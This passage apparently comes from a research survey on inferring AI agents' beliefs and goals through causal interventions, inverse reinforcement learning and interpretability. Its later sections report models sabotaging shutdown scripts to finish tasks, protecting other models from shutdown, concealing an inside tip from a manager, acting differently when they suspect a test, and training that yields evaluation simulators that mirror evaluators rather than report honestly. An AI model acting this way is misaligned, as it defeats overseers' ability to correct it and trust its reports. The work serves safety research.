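*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes the best choice under a large range of interventions on its environment. It proves that these choices determine the causal graph and the probability distribution over all variables with a directed path to the agent's utility (its ancestors), including variables the agent never observes.

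In a small example of this, the floor is now firm, so the mouse ends up wherever it chooses to go, and its utility is 1 if it reaches the cheese. Two keepers put out the cheese, Ann on 70% of days and Ben on the rest. Ann puts it on the right 80% of the time and Ben 40% of the time. The mouse sees neither the keeper nor the cheese, but it knows about any intervention. An observer knows what the mouse wants and sees only which way it goes.

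To find out Ann's habit, the observer first puts Ann on duty every day, and the mouse goes right. The observer then looks for an intervention that leads to the opposite choice, such as placing the cheese on the left by hand. The last step is to mix the two, with Ann on duty with probability $m$ and the cheese on the left by hand otherwise. The mouse knows $m$, but not which of the two happened. If Ann puts the cheese on the right with probability $r$, going right is worth $rm$ and going left is worth $1-rm$. The mouse switches where these are equal:

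$$rm = 1 - rm \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{1}{2m}$$

The mouse goes left when $m$ is below 0.625 and right when it is above, so $r = 0.8$. (Richens and Everitt find the switching point by drawing mixing weights at random and counting how often each choice comes up.)

For Ben, the observer mixes in cheese placed by hand on the right. The switch comes at 0.833, so the matching equation gives a probability of 0.4 that the cheese is on the right when Ben works. Since the two keepers' habits differ, there must be an arrow from keeper to cheese. The observer then leaves the rota unchanged and mixes in cheese placed by hand on the left. The switch at 0.735 shows that the cheese is on the right 68% of the time overall, which is only possible if Ann works on 70% of days. The general proof works backwards from the utility in the same way. Once the probabilities for the variables nearest the utility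 are known, each new equation contains one unknown.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables the environment contains.
- The decision does not affect the variables through which the environment influences utility. This excludes the mouse on ice, and most control and reinforcement learning tasks. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a partial extension in 2025.
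- Some change in the environment would change the best decision. A mouse that only wants to be on the right never switches, so its choices reveal nothing about the keepers.
- The agent knows which intervention is in force, and responds optimally to every mixture of *local* interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value without consulting other variables, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping it. An experimenter can therefore apply one without already knowing the graph.

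Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average.

Real agents make mistakes, but the observer can still recover an approximate model if an agent's *regret*, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy, is at most $\delta$ under every intervention. For small $\delta$, the error in each probability grows in proportion to $\delta$. If the mouse's regret can be as high as 0.05, it could switch anywhere between $m = 0.594$ and $m = 0.656$, and the observer would put Ann's habit between 0.76 and 0.84. If Ben's true figure were 0.78, the observer could not tell the keepers apart and might leave out the arrow between keeper and cheese. Richens and Everitt ran the procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables and showed that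 it can recover the underlying model in practice. But the theorem assumes that the observer can consult the policy without limit. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer would need if each returned only one sampled action.

#### Whose model is it?

Strictly, the procedure recovers a model of the environment. We can learn about the agent's beliefs from it because an agent that chooses well under every intervention must have beliefs that match the environment wherever they matter to its choices. Levine points out that the theorem does not show whether or how the agent represents this model internally.

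The same arithmetic can reveal a false belief. If the mouse thought Ann's figure was 0.6, it would switch at 0.833, and the equation would return 0.6. But this works only if the observer is right about the goal. Suppose the mouse has the correct belief, 0.8, but also likes the right-hand square and values it at 0.2. It then switches at $m = 0.5$. An observer who thinks it wants only cheese would calculate $r = 1$ and wrongly conclude that the mouse believes Ann always puts the cheese on the right.

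The observer could catch this error by placing all the cheese by hand, on the right with probability $m$ and on the left otherwise. A mouse that wants only cheese switches at $m = 0.5$, but this one switches at $m = 0.4$. When the observer sets the odds, the observer can infer the mouse's goal from its behaviour, then use that goal to infer its beliefs about everything else. This again assumes that the mouse accepts the odds it is told, which the backwards reader does not.

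Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for *any* utility function over the same variables. An agent that has learned to pursue one objective across many environments therefore has the knowledge it needs to pursue a different one. Its competence is strong evidence of what it knows, but much weaker evidence of how it will use that knowledge.

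### Giving an agent many goals

The first theorem keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, which the agent receives as an input, such as an instruction to reach one state and then another. The environment has finitely many states and rules that stay the same over time. The agent can observe every state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

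A goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem says that its policy then determines every transition probability $P$ (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) to within

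$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. In a variant of the mouse-on-ice example, suppose the mouse has to try to step right 100 times, and must first commit to landing on the right either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent mouse commits to "more than $k$" when $k$ is well below 75 and to "at most $k$" when $k$ is well above 75, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches shows that a step succeeds about 75% of the time. More steps make this estimate more precise, just as more tosses give a more precise estimate of a coin's bias.

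The example also shows why, surprisingly, an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model. When $k = 85$, "more than $k$" has a chance of less than 1%, so an agent that picks it falls short even if it only has to do a tenth as well as possible. For $P = 0.75$ and $n = 101$, the bound on the error is 0.06 with a failure rate of 10% and 0.09 with a rate of 50%.

The bound is less informative for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the bound for the same depth and a 10% failure rate is 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without knowing about an unlikely accident, which is often what a safety engineer most wants it to know about. The theorem also gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that this can't be improved for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, since even optimal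 behaviour places no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

The experiment compared the average error of world models recovered from trained agents with the greatest goal depth, $n$, at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theory suggests, and the recovered models were accurate even when agents badly violated the theorem's requirement of competence on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise or see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct it.

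The two theorems make different demands:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| Type of task | One decision that leaves the environment unchanged | Many steps, with actions that change the state |
| Hidden variables | Allowed | Not allowed in the original theorem |
| What the observer recovers | Causal graph and distribution over the utility's ancestors | Transition probabilities |

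The second set of demands is closer to how people use AI agents, which get many instructions but rarely face controlled changes to the laws of their environment. But both theorems assume that the agent pursues the goal the observer has in mind. A system that follows an instruction only when doing so serves another objective may fail tasks it understands, and the recovered model would then be wrong or incomplete.

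### Predicting choices when the internal model is unknown

Usually an observer has seen a system in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much the system's behaviour in the first environment reveals about its behaviour in the second. They assume that the AI maximises a known utility according to an internal SCM, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in its training environment. The observer has data on the results of every decision in that environment, but does not know the internal model.

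In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. These patients all recover on treatment 1, but only half recover on treatment 0. Across all patients, 60% recover on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0, so the AI prefers treatment 1. The hospital then deploys the AI on patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

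The training data show how the other 60% of patients fare with bad blood pressure, but not how they would fare if a drug corrected it. With the drug, treatment 1 could work for between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both fit the training data exactly. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients with the drug and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 1. In the second, the rates are 40% and 80%, so the AI would choose treatment 0.

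The AI's *preference gap*, the expected utility it assigns to treatment 1 minus what it assigns to treatment 0, therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. This is narrower than the range of −1 to 1 we would have without data, but it still includes zero, so we cannot rule out either choice.

We can predict more if the new situation was common in training. Suppose a share $s$ of patients have good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them as before. The lowest possible recovery rate for treatment 1 is then $s$, and the highest for treatment 0 is $0.5s + (1-s)$. Once $s$ is above two-thirds, treatment 1 is better in every model that fits the data, and we can be sure the AI will choose it. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test. Whenever the inequality fails for a decision, some internal model that fits the data would lead the AI to choose that decision, so no analysis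 of the same data could rule it out. They call an AI *weakly predictable* if we can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decision we can rule out is the dangerous one.

This does not contradict the first world-model theorem, because Richens and Everitt let the observer watch the agent under every intervention, whereas here the observer sees only the training environment. The bounds are also optimistic in assuming that the observer knows the utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that Bellot and colleagues consider agents that pursue a proxy for the utility, but only one that stays correlated with it in the new environment. A learned objective that diverged from the training objective in the new environment would widen the range of possible behaviour further.

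### Changing a desire or a belief separately

If a model has separate variables for what an agent wants and what it believes, a researcher can change one and leave the other alone. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* does this for its simulated walkers. With $L$ for a walker's lasting preferences, $B$ for its beliefs about which places are open, $K$ for the kind of place it wants, $G$ for its destination and $T$ for its path, the equations are

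$$K := f_K(L, U_K), \qquad G := f_G(K, B, U_G), \qquad T := f_T(G, U_T)$$

where $U_K$, $U_G$ and $U_T$ are independent noise. The map has 24 places in six categories. A neural network estimates an agent's preferences and beliefs from its earlier walks, then predicts its destination from those two estimates and the part of the current walk it has seen. The researchers can therefore edit either estimate and see how the prediction changes.

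These edits came halfway through a walk. Replacing an agent's estimated preferences with a pure preference for another category, such as food, raised the predicted probability of that category by about 34 percentage points on average. Marking the agent's actual destination as closed in its beliefs lowered the predicted probability of that destination by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for agents that were not in the training data. The network had learned the right direction for the effect of belief, but the effect was far too small. In the simulator, agents never head for a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero.

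In a stricter test, the simulated agent received the same new belief or desire and chose a destination again. The network's top prediction matched this choice in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the condition, and the choice was among its top five in 33% to 47%, which is better than chance. Belief was probably harder to learn because agents thought at most five of the 24 places were closed. The network had little need of the belief estimate for ordinary destination predictions, since removing it changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

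The simulator supplied the beliefs and preferences for training, and the researchers do not claim that behaviour alone would have revealed them. For real people, they suggest looking for natural experiments, such as when someone changes route just after a transport closure is announced.

### Knowing and telling

Asking the system what it believes could avoid the need to infer its beliefs from behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses CIDs to study whether training can guarantee an honest answer. One CID describes the real environment, and another describes the agent's subjective model of it. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct in the real environment, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's subjective model.

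For a very capable agent, the true answer to a question is also the honest one, provided the agent's observations are enough to settle the question. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent's model of the environment gets closer to the truth as its behaviour gets closer to optimal under all interventions. Beyond some level of capability, the agent's best guess is always correct, so rewarding true answers would seem to be a good way to train for honesty.

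The evaluator who gives the reward may not be able to tell what is true. Suppose an AI labels code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks its answers. In training, the engineer is always right, so an AI that reports its own best guess and an AI that predicts what the engineer would say give the same answers and earn the same reward. Later, both AIs detect a bug too subtle for the engineer. The first labels the code "incorrect", but the second, which the paper calls an *evaluation simulator*, labels it "correct" because the engineer would. As with the mouse that goes right, the behaviour is ambiguous, because "correct" could come from an honest AI that missed the bug or from an evaluation simulator that found it.

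The paper proves two results about this:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

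The first result is subject to Richens and Everitt's restrictions, including the one on decisions that change the environment. Both results assume that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to ensure, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that isn't in the agent's model.

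The second result shows that training may go wrong, which rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often this would happen. Real training algorithms favour some networks over others that score equally well, and one of these algorithms might happen to favour honest networks. But the developers could not confirm this from the training record, because both kinds of AI produce the same record.

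### Beliefs that shift with the context

So far the agent has had one set of beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that the beliefs of language models are much less stable than those of people or animals. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly under questioning that they think its belief about its identity had really changed. But when a prompt cast a model as a character in an implausible story, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. A description of a situation can therefore either change what a model believes or act as an instruction to play a part. We are also unsure what language models want, so two of the three parts of the triad are uncertain.

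This is a serious problem for using the switching method on a language model. The method combines answers from many interventions, and with a language model each intervention would probably be a different prompt. If the prompts change the model's beliefs, the answers may be inconsistent. Suppose a model in the mouse's place acts as if Ann's figure were 0.6 whenever a prompt puts her on duty, but 0.8 when the prompt describes the normal rota. The observer would get 0.6 for Ann, 0.4 for Ben and 0.68 overall, and calculate from these that Ann works 140% of days. The observer can tell that this result is wrong because it is impossible, but with slightly different numbers they would get a plausible causal model that the system never held in any context.

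The theorems still hold, because an agent whose beliefs shifted in ways that mattered would make poor choices and so fail to meet their conditions. The objection is that current language models may not meet those conditions. One response is to hold most of the prompt fixed and treat the model in that context as the agent, as with the policy $\pi_c$ earlier. The recovered beliefs would then belong to the model in that context and might not carry over to others. The prediction bounds need the same caution, since they assume that the AI's internal model stays the same between training and deployment. Honesty also becomes harder to define, because an answer can match what the model believes in one conversation and contradict what it believes in the next.

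Researchers who train a belief into a model's weights still have to check that the model holds it, because training on invented documents sometimes fails to implant the intended belief, especially an implausible one, according to Smith and colleagues. They see more promise in agents that write software or use tools. When a model contradicts itself in plain conversation, it is unclear which statement to trust. If an agent says a file is useless but then takes care to back it up, its action is better evidence of what it believes.

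## Telling apart objectives that fit the same training

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent believes will usually find that its behaviour in one environment fits many objectives. Ng and Russell described the full set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that set out how to infer rewards from behaviour. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the result, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

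$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

$R$ lists the reward for each state, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the expected discounted total reward that the policy earns from each state, so the inequality means that no other action would lead to states with a higher total on average.

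If a mouse can move freely between two squares and always chooses the right-hand one, the inequality reduces to $R(\text{right}) \ge R(\text{left})$. Rewards of 1 for right and 0 for left satisfy it, as do 6 and 5, or 0 and 0. The last pair makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can rule it out.

Amin and Singh separate two sources of this ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in their units or zero point, which doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh also put the constant reward in this group. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment we observed but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Only the second kind of ambiguity matters for safety, and further experiments can reduce it.

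### Which data rule out which rewards

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains undetermined after unlimited data of various kinds. They let the reward depend on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. One class of equivalent rewards comes from *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number $\Phi$ and sets

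$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a mouse has to pass through a door to reach some cheese, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its discounted total from the start is 0.9. Now let $\Phi$ be 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the door gives 0.9, and going on to the cheese gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so the total is still 0.9. The mouse still goes on to the cheese, even though its only positive reward now comes from reaching the door, because standing still there gives $-0.1$ a step and turning back gives $-1$. The same cancellation happens in every maze, provided the discount rate stays the same.

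*Redistribution* is more dangerous. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. On the ice, where moves succeed 75% of the time, choosing right is worth 0.75 on average to the place-seeking mouse, which earns 1 for landing on the right and 0 for landing on the left. A second mouse has the same rewards when it chooses left, but when it chooses right it earns 0.6 for landing on the right and 1.2 for slipping to the left. Choosing right is still worth $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.75$, so we can't tell the two mice apart by their behavior on this ice. If the ice instead reverses 75% of moves, the first mouse chooses left, while the second chooses right and earns 1.05 on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can give an action any expected reward in a new environment if the action's results have different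 probabilities there.

| What the observer has, in unlimited amounts | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| A policy that makes costly mistakes less often, at a known rate | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between whole runs | Shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states; rewards for transitions that no run reaches |
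| Preferences between lotteries over whole runs | The same, plus the scale of the reward |
| Noisy comparisons between any parts of runs | Rewards for impossible transitions only |

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its objective than one that acts perfectly, because how often it makes each mistake shows how much it expects to lose by making it. Asking an agent which of two options it prefers reveals still more, but this only works if the agent can answer, and a language model's stated preferences may not drive its behaviour.

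The other remedy is to watch the same agent in several environments. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can choose where each action leads. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by having it choose between pairs. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states, and the odds at which it switches give that state's reward. One experiment can test many states at once, so about 21 experiments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the range. Real experimenters have less control over the environment. When Amin and Singh could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze with rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the best single-maze method still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

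Under stronger assumptions, two environments can be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents whose policies maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. If two such agents have sufficiently different discount rates or transition probabilities, and a single reward fits both policies, then the policies determine that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether the environments differ enough. A matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount rates must have rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The two environments together have $2|S|$ unknown state values, so this rank leaves only the constant undetermined.

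These theorems define rewards over states and actions, not over their results, so they exclude redistribution by assumption. They also assume that the agent performs well on its own objective in both environments, but a frozen network may not.

### Goal misgeneralisation as a causal graph

*Goal misgeneralisation* is what happens when training leaves such an ambiguity open and the system settles on the wrong candidate. Imagine a game in which the agent sees where a coin is ($K$), goes left or right ($D$), and either collects the coin or does not ($G$):

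$$K \dashrightarrow D, \qquad D \to G \leftarrow K$$

In training, the coin is always on the right. The agent's utility could be $G$, in which case it seeks the coin, or it could depend only on $D$, in which case it tries to be on the right. With $K$ fixed, the two utilities are equal whatever the agent does, so more training levels would not show which one the agent has.

A soft intervention on $K$ tells the two objectives apart. If someone places the coin on the left or right with equal probability, instead of in a fixed position, an agent that seeks the coin still collects it every time, while one that goes right collects it half the time. Only the levels with the coin on the left distinguish the agents. Suppose each kind of agent goes the wrong way by mistake in one level out of ten. When the coin is on the left, a trip to the right is then nine times as likely from an agent whose objective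 is to go right, and three such trips make the ratio 729 to 1.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment in CoinRun, the game in which Ward and colleagues later tested for intention. Only the coin earned reward, and in training it was always next to the wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

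An agent running to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced where it went.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the two-sided game above, an agent that always goes right would miss only one coin in a hundred after the same change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a follow-up, repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agents went on to collect coins anywhere. Variety helped less when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until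 the region was quite large.

Moving the coin ruled out "seek the coin" as the main objective, but both "move right" and "go to the wall" were still possible. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy had therefore not adopted the critic's objective, which was itself mistaken.

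Two of their other experiments involve different pairs of variables. In one, a mouse that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time ($n = 102$). Colour therefore mattered more than shape, though neither choice is wrong unless the designers say which feature they meant. In the other, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still made detours to collect keys they could not use.

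Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using the agent and device descriptions of Orseau and colleagues. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets low reward in testing but its behaviour is still better described as pursuing a goal than as following a fixed rule. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a probability of over 99.9% of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of about 7%. The second policy was no longer competent, so its behaviour was little evidence of any objective.

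More recent work searches automatically for levels that separate the objectives. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. An agent that runs to the end of the level falls far short when the coin is far from the end. Selecting levels where the agent earns the least reward can fail, because some levels offer little reward to any agent.

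### Rival objectives in language models

Researchers can test what a chatbot is aiming for by changing one fact in its prompt or surroundings. Shutdown is a good example. Palisade Research reported that models working through maths problems sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut down their machine. Such a model might value its own survival, or it might just be trying to finish the problems.

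Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in variations of the same situation, with 1,000 runs per condition. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would trigger the shutdown, so a run failed even if the model only saved its answers first.

| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives mid-task | 7% |
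| User has said to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| User has said that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The last condition separates the hypotheses best because a model whose only objective is to finish its task now has nothing to lose, while a model with survival as an objective has as much to lose as before. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three conditions.

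Making the priority explicit is a weaker test because, as a critic pointed out in the comments, a model might have a reason to avoid shutdown but give more weight to a clear instruction. The critic added that avoiding shutdown *in order to* finish a task is the kind of instrumental goal that worries people. A member of the team replied that a model protecting one assigned task does not show a general tendency to protect itself. Both points can be right. The experiment is good evidence against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, though the team accepts that a mild one could remain, but it doesn't show that resisting shutdown to finish a task is harmless.

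Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It also found that the wording of the instruction mattered, but clearer instructions did not fully eliminate the resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. Findings on other forms of sabotage conflict in a similar way. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that scheming for self-preservation almost disappears when prompts no longer stress the importance of the goal. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models protected *other* models from shutdown even without that emphasis in the prompt, so the emphasis cannot fully explain that behavior.

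In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) changed several possible causes of concealment separately. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played Alpha, a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and had to tell a manager whether it had received one. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before sampling an answer, because sampling can produce one that the model ranks lower.

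When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The models' answers therefore depended on whether the manager could still be misled, which a habit of denial alone would not explain. But the effect varied greatly with the phrasing of the question. In Gemma, it was 59 points for positively framed questions and 8 points for negatively framed ones.

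Shkolnikov then told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns, and varied whether concealment kept the trade's gains or forfeited them. A system pursuing returns should conceal more when concealment keeps the gains and less when it forfeits them. Yet the instruction increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points respectively in Gemma and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. Perhaps a profit-seeking character tends to be secretive regardless of the payoff. But in these same conditions, the models fell below the required standard on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs. A model that pursued returns but misunderstood the payoffs could produce the same pattern, so the pattern could reflect either the models' goals or their beliefs.

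In a further test, the models were told that Alpha's gains were fictional and that their own performance would earn a separate score. The score shifted their answers by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. Both objectives apparently had some influence, so it may be a mistake to ask which one the model "really" had. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the two sets of stakes were not comparable.

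Such experiments also reveal explanations that nobody had proposed at the start. *Why did my model do that* traces one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier parts of its transcript. The researchers found that changing the prompt or environment was their most effective way to check a suspected motive, but they warn that it is hard to know what a given change affects.

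### Robust objectives

We can now define what these tests look for. Let $\mathcal I$ be a stated family of interventions. An objective $\mathcal U$ is *robust* over $\mathcal I$ if, with one fixed level of skill $\beta$, it beats chance by at least a margin $m > 0$ in predicting the system's choices under every intervention $i$ that gives it a preference between the options:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,i}\left[\log \pi^{\,i}_{\mathcal U,\beta}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right] \ge m$$

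Here $\pi^{\,i}_{\mathcal U,\beta}$ is the policy that $\mathcal U$ predicts after the intervention, calculated as for MEG. $\mathcal U$ must rank some policies above others under at least one intervention in the family, which excludes constant utilities.

Suppose an agent goes right 90% of the time, wherever the coin is, and the coin is on the left in 1% of levels. Averaged over all levels, "wants to be on the right" scores 0.37 and "wants the coin" scores 0.35. A measure like MEG, which depends on how often each situation comes up, would hardly distinguish them. With the coin on the left, the scores are 0.37 and −1.39, so "wants the coin" does far worse than a random guess. Only "wants to be on the right" is robust over a family that contains both positions. The definition gives a rare situation as much weight as a common one, which is what we want if the rare situation is where the system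 could do harm.

No theorem determines which interventions belong in the family. Moving only the coin cannot separate "move right" from "go to the wall", and opening the wall as well still leaves "move right" indistinguishable from "move away from the start". Adding interventions makes the claim stronger, but if a change is so strange that the agent can no longer play, its behaviour is little evidence of its objective. The proof about redistribution also means that we can infer nothing about environments outside the family without some assumption, such as a preference for simple objectives. A sensible family covers the ways deployment could differ from training and includes at least one intervention to separate each pair of objectives that would matter if we confused them.

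The interventions also need a suitable starting environment. According to *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, researchers easily overlook conflicting instructions or nudges in a test environment and then end up explaining those instead of the model's motives. The shutdown environment had this flaw because the user had asked for two incompatible things.

### Changing objectives and recognised tests

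So far we have assumed that the system has the same objective in every context. Suppose instead that an agent seeks coins in daylight levels and runs right in night levels. If the coin is always on the left and half the levels are dark, the agent goes left half the time. Neither objective predicts the pooled results better than chance, although the two predict the agent's behaviour perfectly when daylight and night levels are analysed separately. Testing only in daylight is worse, because the agent will then appear to seek coins in all levels. The inference holds only for contexts like those tested, and the observer may not know which feature of the context matters.

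A contradiction between environments can at least reveal the problem, as when no single reward fits two policies. In *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked in a continuation of its own run, but never when the same run was presented as someone else's. One commenter took this as a sign that the model had no fixed motive to find. The model's judgement may instead depend on whose act it is judging, and an objective that includes this as a variable might still be robust.

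A system that recognises a test creates a different difficulty. Let $X$ be the fact that an experimenter means to change, and $T$ whether the situation looks like a test. A clumsy intervention $i$ changes both:

$$i \to X \to D, \qquad i \to T \to D$$

Any change in behaviour may then result from a change in $T$ and give no evidence about the objective. If $T$ stays the same in every condition, the comparison is sound, but the result applies to deployment only if the system behaves the same way when nothing looks like a test. Suppose a model always allows shutdown when it suspects a test and does so 80% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, researchers will observe a 2% failure rate, although the rate is 20% when the model doesn't suspect a test.

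Suspicion of a test can also lead a model to resist shutdown. In the Google DeepMind experiment, 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle, as did 89% of the non-compliant runs where the user had told it in advance to comply. Gemini may have resisted because it treated getting around the notice as the real task. These figures cover only non-compliant runs, so they do not show whether suspicion made resistance more likely. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much the situation looks like a test while keeping everything else about the shutdown the same.

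## Objectives represented inside the network

Behavioural tests show what a system does in situations an experimenter can create, and a system that recognises a test may act differently elsewhere. Anyone with access to a network's weights can also study how it arrives at an action. Each layer of a network computes numbers, called *activations*, from those of the layer before. An experimenter can read and overwrite these numbers, so the network is itself a structural causal model. Its variables are the activations, its weights fix the equations, and overwriting an activation is a hard intervention.

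This model is complete but hard to use, because it may have millions of variables and none of them is labelled "goal". *Causal abstraction* relates it to a simpler model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a version suited to neural networks. Let $\mathcal L$ be the network and $\mathcal H$ a high-level model with only a few variables. An *alignment* gives each high-level variable its own group of activations, and a function that translates the group's values into values of that variable. It ignores any activations left over. Together, these functions give a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the high-level model, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other. $\mathcal H$ is an abstraction of $\mathcal L$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

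$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

$\mathrm{Solve}$ stands for the values of all the variables when the model runs. Intervening on the network and translating the result must therefore give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention in the simple model. The alignment specifies where the network represents each high-level variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the two answers does not by itself show this.

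The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the network on a *source* input and records one group of activations, then runs it on a *base* input and overwrites the same group with the recorded values. The high-level model predicts the resulting output. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction.

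### A goal variable with two values

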